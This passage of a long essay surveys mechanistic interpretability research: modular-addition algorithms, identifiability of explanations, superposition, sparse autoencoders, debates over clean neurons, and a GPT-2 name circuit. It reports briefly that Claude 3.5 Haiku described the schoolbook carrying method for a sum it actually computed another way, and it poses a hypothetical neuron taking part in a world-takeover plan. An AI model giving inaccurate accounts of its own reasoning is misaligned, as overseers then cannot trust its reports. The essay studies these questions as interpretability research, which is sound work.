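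The algorithm described above, called the Clock, has to multiply the coordinates of one number by the coordinates of the other. Attention can do this, but a network with fixed attention has no such step. The Pizza algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points. For 5 and 9 the average is (−0.43, −0.25), a point inside the circle at 210°, which is half of 420°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 modulo 12 has its midpoint on one line through the centre, which runs from 30° to 210°. The midpoint for 1 and 1, for example, is at 30°. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

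Since both ends of a line stand for the same answer, the algorithm needs absolute values. Two neurons that replace negative inputs with zero can easily compute one. The first outputs *x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and their sum is |*x*|.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock does not. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, so they can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The signal for the right answer gets weaker as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That one circle gave the right answer for only 33% of pairs. The full network reached 100% by running several imperfect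 copies of the algorithm in parallel, on circles that were weak for different pairs.

The researchers could move networks from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm by varying how much of the learned attention they kept. The transition was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study.

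### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the original theorem, a few small remainders can determine a large number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to different implementations of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph. The implementations can use different data structures and produce very different machine code while following the same algorithm.

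Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and question whether trained networks ever use the Clock. They analysed hundreds of networks, as well as a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each circle, they studied all its neurons as one group. In both published networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to those neurons, and the points formed the same filled disc, which was supposed to be typical of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally, and they limit their results to modular addition.

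Part of this disagreement is about what the neurons of the supposed Clock network compute, which more experiments can settle. The rest is about which differences between networks matter. In ordinary software, the design usually shows whether the choice between a queue and a linked list matters. Nobody designed the trained network, so researchers have to choose the level of detail at which two networks count as running the same program.

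A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways to reorder a list. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team concluded these networks in effect represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another team studied networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on sets of equivalent permutations.

The choice of variables can even determine whether a network looks readable at all. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers broke these networks down into the same waves as before, they found a mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead uses waves suited to multiplication, and most of the clutter disappears. The network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder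 of a power of 3. The number 2 corresponds to 3² and 6 to 3³, so their product corresponds to 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. Adding the exponents is itself modular addition, which a network can do on circles.

This result supports Olah's emphasis on variables, since the multiplication networks became readable once someone described them using the right ones. The circles also appear outside transformers that read number tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

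### Arithmetic in language models

All of these networks learned a single operation from a complete and tidy set of examples. Language models learn sums as a tiny part of learning to predict text, and the methods researchers have found in them are messier.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes the method language models use for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". In the models studied, which included Llama 3 and Pythia, many of the important neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or an even number among the inputs. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its pattern. Many neurons together support the right answer, and none determines it alone.

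In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more order in similar models. They fitted a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, to the models' representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. Position along the helix tracks a number's size, while circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 track its remainders. They argue that the models combine two helices much as the Clock algorithm combines two points on a circle. The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that follows the circle with period 10 would respond to certain last digits, so someone looking only at that neuron could reasonably call it a heuristic.

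*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, examined how the model adds 36 and 59 using an attribution graph, which traces how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as roughly 92, and the other determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the paths in the graph.

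The variables in this account have names that anyone can understand, such as "ends in 5", so in this respect the network resembles a program. The expectation of one underlying algorithm is less well supported. A programmer could write a program that estimates the sum, works out the last digit and combines the two, but nothing guarantees that the network uses the same method for 360 + 590, or for the same sum written in words.

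### How many explanations fit one network?

The studies so far each propose an explanation and test whether it fits the network. Even if it fits well, a different explanation might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try a very large number of candidate explanations.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" divides the field's methods into two strategies. *Where-then-what* finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then interprets the circuit's parts. *What-then-where* starts with a candidate algorithm, then searches the network's activations for the algorithm's variables.

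Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it. For the where-then-what strategy, they ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, keeping only readings consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

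For the what-then-where strategy, they tested two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. To find out whether a network runs such an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to the network and the algorithm side by side:

1. Run the "not both" algorithm on the inputs 1 and 1. "A or B" is 1 and "not both" is 0, so the output is 0.
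2. Replace "not both" with its value for the inputs 1 and 0, which is 1. The output changes to 1.
3. Do the same in the network. Take the neurons that supposedly hold "not both", and copy their activations from the run on 1 and 0 into the run on 1 and 1.
4. Check whether the network's output also changes to 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons that scored perfectly, including several for each algorithm, so by this standard the same network runs both.

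The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

The task's simplicity probably inflates these counts. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ by only a connection or two. A language model has far more inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts to assign roles to. The same team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its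 last few layers alone.

Many source programs can also compile to the same ordinary binary. This does not stop a reverse engineer, because all the candidate programs agree on what each instruction does to each memory location. The competing explanations of the XOR network disagree about what individual neurons do. A neuron that holds "A or B" in one explanation may hold something else in another, or play no part at all.

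Whether this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that one explanation may be enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They draw an analogy to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. The analogy is less reassuring for predicting how a network will behave on new inputs, because two explanations can agree on every input researchers have tested and then disagree on the next one.

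### When every algorithm fits

Interchange interventions come from a more general theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. With this definition, researchers can test the claim that a network runs a particular program.

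Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on which maps between the two researchers allow. The strictest maps give each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons. Networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers usually allow linear maps, which can, for example, rotate the space of activations before assigning directions to variables. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if nonlinear maps are allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

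One of these assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations contain enough information to identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input from the activations and compute every variable of the desired algorithm from it. The map itself then contains the algorithm that the researchers believe they have found in the network. Similarly, a fake decompiler with a chess program's source code hidden inside it could print that code for any file it received.

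Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They used untrained language models with random weights, which cannot complete sentences like the earlier one about Anna, Tom and the coin. With flexible maps, these models still matched an algorithm for the task at an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map required therefore gives some information about the network, even where the score gives none.

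One reply is to keep the maps linear. The proof then no longer applies, and the best examples in the field need only linear maps. In the network that adds modulo 113, ten linear directions in the neurons' activations carry the cosines and sines for the five circles. However, allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite increasing evidence that they do not always do so. Nobody has a principled rule for how far to relax the limit. Researchers who relax it may find real variables that a linear map would miss, but they also risk finding variables that exist only in the map.

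Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm each one runs. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample variants by altering parts of each network outside its circuit, which should not affect how it does the task. They then measure whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is 0 if they always are and 1 if the two groups are indistinguishable by similarity.

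To check the method, they wrote six programs in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, so these networks do have source code. Each program determines whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

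Sun and Toneva also tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on the task with names. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why.

Unlike a test with unrestricted maps, this one can fail, so a high score is evidence that two networks work in the same way, though it doesn't show how they work. The test also relies on a linear measure of similarity, and researchers have to know a network's circuit before they can alter the parts outside it. For the XOR network, they would first have to choose among 85 circuits.

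## Are neurons or learned features the basic parts of a network?

Researchers need a list of a network's parts before they can read it as a program or draw it as a circuit. An electronics engineer can take such a list from a catalogue, where a resistor has a part number and a datasheet. An identical resistor behaves the same way in any other device.

Researchers first hoped that neurons would be the basic parts of a network. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things, so they trained separate networks to find features, which they hoped would be better candidates. The features they found depended on how they searched. In late 2026, two studies from the company Goodfire reported that most neurons do have one main job. Other researchers dispute what counts as one job and how much of a network the tests cover.

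### The cat-and-car neuron

The curve detectors in *Zoom In* each had one clear function. This mattered because, according to a companion article, *Curve Detectors*, researchers could hope to reverse-engineer a network completely if every neuron was meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. The article immediately acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful.

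The most famous exception was a neuron deep in the same image classifier, InceptionV1, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its activation alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car. A circuit that included this neuron would mix the network's processing of cats with its processing of cars.

Polysemanticity is what researchers observe in such a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* addresses the common confusion between the two. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. Feature A raises both neurons by 1, and feature B raises only the first. The first neuron is polysemantic, but the network has no more features than neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Anyone who knows the arrangement can read A from the second neuron and B from the difference between the two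 neurons.

A comment on the post adds that a neuron or direction may also stand for a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics could look at a direction that tracks entropy and see only a jumble.

### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition sounds impossible at first, because a space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn to do it anyway. They trained tiny networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h*, then recover the original:

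*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. To recover a feature's value, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction and adds a constant *b*. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

When the five features were active most of the time, the network used its two dimensions to store only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

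Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so if only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, each of its neighbours gets a false signal, called interference, of cos 72° = 0.31. The two features on the far side get cos 144° = −0.81, which ReLU sets to 0. Adding a constant of −0.31 to every score removes the neighbours' interference too, but lowers feature 1's score to 0.69. The network can restore this to 1 by making all the directions a little longer and adjusting the constant to match.

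The trick depends on features being active one at a time. The table gives the scores for three inputs, with directions of length 1.

| Active features | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | Feature 1 at 0.69 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | Features 1 and 2 at 1.00 |
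| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | Feature 2 at 0.31 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and outputs one that is absent. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs, so the network gains more from storing three extra features than it loses in errors. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and errors are too frequent for the pentagon to be useful.

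Both numbers in *h* respond to several features. A researcher who treated each number as a part with one function would find two polysemantic parts, when the real structure is five directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may also be noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every neuron has one meaning, but they say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from their toy models to real networks.

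### A second network to find the features

If a network does store its features as overlapping directions, its true parts are those directions, and researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. It takes an activation vector *h* from the network under study and rewrites it as a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

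*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The list *f* shows how active each dictionary entry is, and it is usually many times longer than *h*. Training minimizes the difference between *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ* plus, in the standard version, a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries in *f*.

The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. Feature 1 on its own produces the vector (1, 0). An autoencoder with all five directions in its dictionary could reconstruct this vector from 1 unit of feature 1, or from 1.62 units each of features 2 and 5, whose vertical parts cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the first. That reconstruction is also correct in the toy model, because the data consist of features that are rarely active together, whereas researchers have to assume this for a language model.

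Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A human rater scored how well an explanation fitted each neuron and each learned feature, out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12. The method also worked on InceptionV1, the original test case. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that it split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered.

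### Features that depend on the search

If the learned features were the network's own parts, two searches of the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Older kinds of autoencoder were more consistent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

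The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from large autoencoders into small ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries had missed information. But many features in the large dictionaries were not basic parts, because a further autoencoder trained on the features split them into smaller pieces. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into pieces for scientists, Germany and famous people.

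In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features come from training by applying the method to transformers with random weights. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another used the explanation to predict where the feature is active. The features received scores similar to those from trained models. One likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. Random weights still turn the same word into similar vectors, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can easily describe it. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a network uses the feature in its computation.

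Features can also be hard to describe accurately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular account of the field, says a feature supposedly for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection.

The dictionaries also leave out part of what the network does. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimates that replacing the original activations at one layer of a language model with the reconstruction *ĥ* usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thinks many people miss this because papers report the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes more training than the last.

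In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested sparse autoencoders as a practical tool. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

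Simple baselines also did better on AxBench, a benchmark that includes steering, although *Methodological disaster zone* describes a reply that disputes this result. Both tasks test usefulness, and a probe can be better than a dictionary at finding harmful requests without explaining anything about how the model processes them.

### Circles and pieces of weights

Some properties may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that three language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, place the days of the week around a circle. They found the circles by grouping autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. Two of the models used such circles to answer questions like "What day is two days after Monday?", much as the networks in the previous section added numbers on a clock face. A list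 with a separate direction for each day would be accurate, but it would omit the order of the days, which the calculation needs.

Another group of researchers gave up on dividing the activations and divided the weights instead, a method called parameter decomposition. A weight matrix can always be written as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the weight matrix measures how far its input points along one direction, *v*, and outputs that amount along another direction, *u*. A matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways. The method looks for a split in which the pieces add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed for each input, meaning that all the others can be removed without changing the output.

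For the pentagon, the natural pieces are the five columns of *W*. If an input contains only feature 1, removing every column but the first doesn't change the network's output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) recovered almost exactly these pieces with a method that wasn't given the features. A later version of the method, from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), tests pieces by removing random amounts of the ones that seem unnecessary, and works on somewhat larger networks.

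This approach has a clear advantage over sparse autoencoders because its pieces add up to the network's actual weights, so by construction no part of the network is left unexplained. But the two papers tested it on small networks where the right answer was known. Researchers also still have to choose how strongly to favour few pieces over simple ones, and that choice can change the list of parts.

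### The V-shaped neuron

Meanwhile, some researchers kept studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, so explaining a behaviour with neurons need not take more parts than explaining it with learned features. If so, researchers can avoid the reconstruction error by using neurons, which are already in the network. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, building each feature from a few neurons that are active together. It finds that related features reuse the same combinations.

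The larger challenge came on 15 October 2026, in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, which studies and sells interpretability methods. He argues that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence for superposition. He now believes the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle contain a V.

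Other images seem to fit the V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames, and reports that round shapes push the neuron's activation the other way. The cat legs on the original list are a less obvious match. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision, which clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

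The dobermann and the snail are better evidence than the pool table. A clever person can find something in common between almost any group of things, so a description has to rule images out as well as in. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, uses an imaginary neuron to show that a jumble can have a hidden theme. The neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But Italy produces so many things that the example also shows how easily a theme can be found afterwards. "Made in Italy" would be a convincing description only if the neuron ignored, say, French sports cars.

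Cammarata explains neurons whose inputs share no single property as the result of "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron extends during training from its first meaning to related ones, and then to meanings related to those. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps in between. Superposition leads to a different prediction, since it allows a network to combine features precisely because they are unrelated and rarely occur together.

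He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99% to 100% are in the improved network. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smallest networks should mix unrelated features the most. Instead, he found coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is the best evidence in the essay that superposition isn't why InceptionV1's neurons are hard to interpret, though it rests on one researcher's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

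Results from another old image classifier, AlexNet (2012), suggest that neurons are not always the best parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the network's most important neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's argument about architecture might explain the difference, but then we would need to know which networks have the right architecture.

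### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's claims about language models attracted more attention. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, his team used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

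A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the original transformer, a neuron's output could not be negative, but modern language models compute each activation as a product of two numbers, called the gate and the up value:

activation = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can be strongly active in either direction, and Goodfire examines each direction, or pole, separately. A neuron that responds to legal language when positive and to football when negative would count as two poles with one job each, so the 90% is not the share of neurons with one job.

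The blog thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison. The model, the tools and the standard for success all changed. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL again. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The change is due to better tools, a looser standard or both, but we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

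Better tools clearly explain some of it. thezvi quotes the essay's example of a neuron in a frontier model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. The addresses contained words with "pr" once decoded, and so did the Bengali once translated. In 2023, researchers had to notice such connections themselves or rely on a much weaker language model.

Cammarata says that the share of neurons with only one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if these count as offshoots of the *Titanic*, but three under a stricter standard. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and advises against relying too heavily on any single score.

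### What the companion study measured

In November, Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical study behind the essay. They avoid some of the argument about what counts as one thing by asking how the network uses each neuron. They trace which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output, then group firings with similar patterns into "modes". In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one that was overwhelmingly important. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

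The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. To find out which activations matter, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

This result leaves researchers less to interpret, since they can concentrate on a neuron's strongest firings. But inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that one further expert in each layer, which processes every token, stayed untouched. The 92.2% doesn't include that expert's neurons. Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies, because a model that already predicts well may need a lot of extra training to reduce its loss by 2.9%.

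inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even the lower figure is almost three times the 7.8% in Goodfire's model. The number of neurons needed for each token went the other way, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Larger models are therefore cleaner as a proportion, but anyone who wants to explain a single prediction has more neurons to go through.

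Goodfire also tested whether its descriptions of neurons predict when the neurons fire. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a short description, which a separate language model used to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

This test is fairly easy because a random passage is unlikely to mention ships. A judge could pick out the *Titanic* neuron's passages using a description as vague as "ships". Passages about the *Lusitania* would be a harder test of whether the description is exact.

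The figure could also mislead someone using a description to search ordinary text. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge has a 5% error rate both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 where the neuron fires, but would also wrongly pick out 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of its selections would be right.

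Two other tests of the descriptions were more demanding. In the first, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, then substituted activations that a language model had simulated from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. The method worked for strong activations, and because it replaced the neuron's behaviour token by token, a vague description would probably fail. In the second, agents used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about individual neurons. If researchers simulated thousands of neurons at once, though, the remaining errors could add up.

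The results also depend on which texts the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated, and would like to see the tests repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on these inputs.

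### Would clean neurons settle the question?

Some reactions to the essay were extravagant, and an OpenAI employee called it a possible "major moment in scientific history". IBTimes UK reported that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

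This disagreement is partly about words, and studying modes makes it easier to test. Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars. If the same earlier neurons drive it in both cases and the same later neurons use its output in the same way, the network treats the two alike, whatever people call the neuron. But if later neurons handle the two cases differently, the neuron has two jobs, even if one phrase can describe both.

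Cammarata's evidence also concerns neurons, but a network can have superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions in the stream can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' contributions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can occur in places like the residual stream, which has no neurons to be polysemantic. Even if every neuron had one clear function, researchers would still need a way to separate the signals in the stream. The activations of the MLP neurons also would not show what the attention heads do.

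An engineer using a parts list assumes that each part has its own job and that someone who knows the parts can work out what the device will do. Nanda's other objection is to the second assumption. He worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that their picture is complete. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks, and nobody would discover this by studying either one alone. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so researchers can't check every combination and have to find out which ones the network uses.

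## Does a behaviour have a circuit with definite boundaries?

An electronics engineer can draw a line around the amplifier on a circuit board, and only a few wires will cross it. Researchers who report a circuit for some behaviour of a language model draw a similar line, but the architecture does not determine where it goes. Each attention head can read whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, for example, has incoming connections from 108 earlier heads, nine MLPs and the original token vectors.

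To find the boundary of a circuit, researchers have to measure how much each connection matters to the behaviour and decide which ones are too weak to include, because they can't follow the wires until they end. This can give a fairly clear boundary in compiled and specially trained networks, but in ordinary language models the boundary often changes with the test and the prompts.

### Twenty-six heads for one name

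The sentence about Anna, Tom and the coin is an example of the task performed by the most studied circuit in language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigated how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On sentences generated from 15 templates, its logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one.

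They worked backwards from the output. Path patching showed them which heads affect the logits directly, then which heads affect those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Three of the groups carry out a method that a person might also use:

1. *Duplicate token heads* work at the second "Tom". They attend to the first "Tom" and pass on its position, which signals that this name has already appeared.
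2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, "Tom") work at the end of the text. They pick up the signal and reduce the next group's attention to "Tom".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the name that is left, "Anna", and raise its logit.

Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name in another way. Negative name mover heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, and backup name mover heads take over if researchers remove the name movers.

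The label "name mover" has better support than most. Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds "Anna" by detecting that "Tom" appears twice, as the account holds, then repeating "Anna" should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, the model ranked the wrong name above it 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name instead had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

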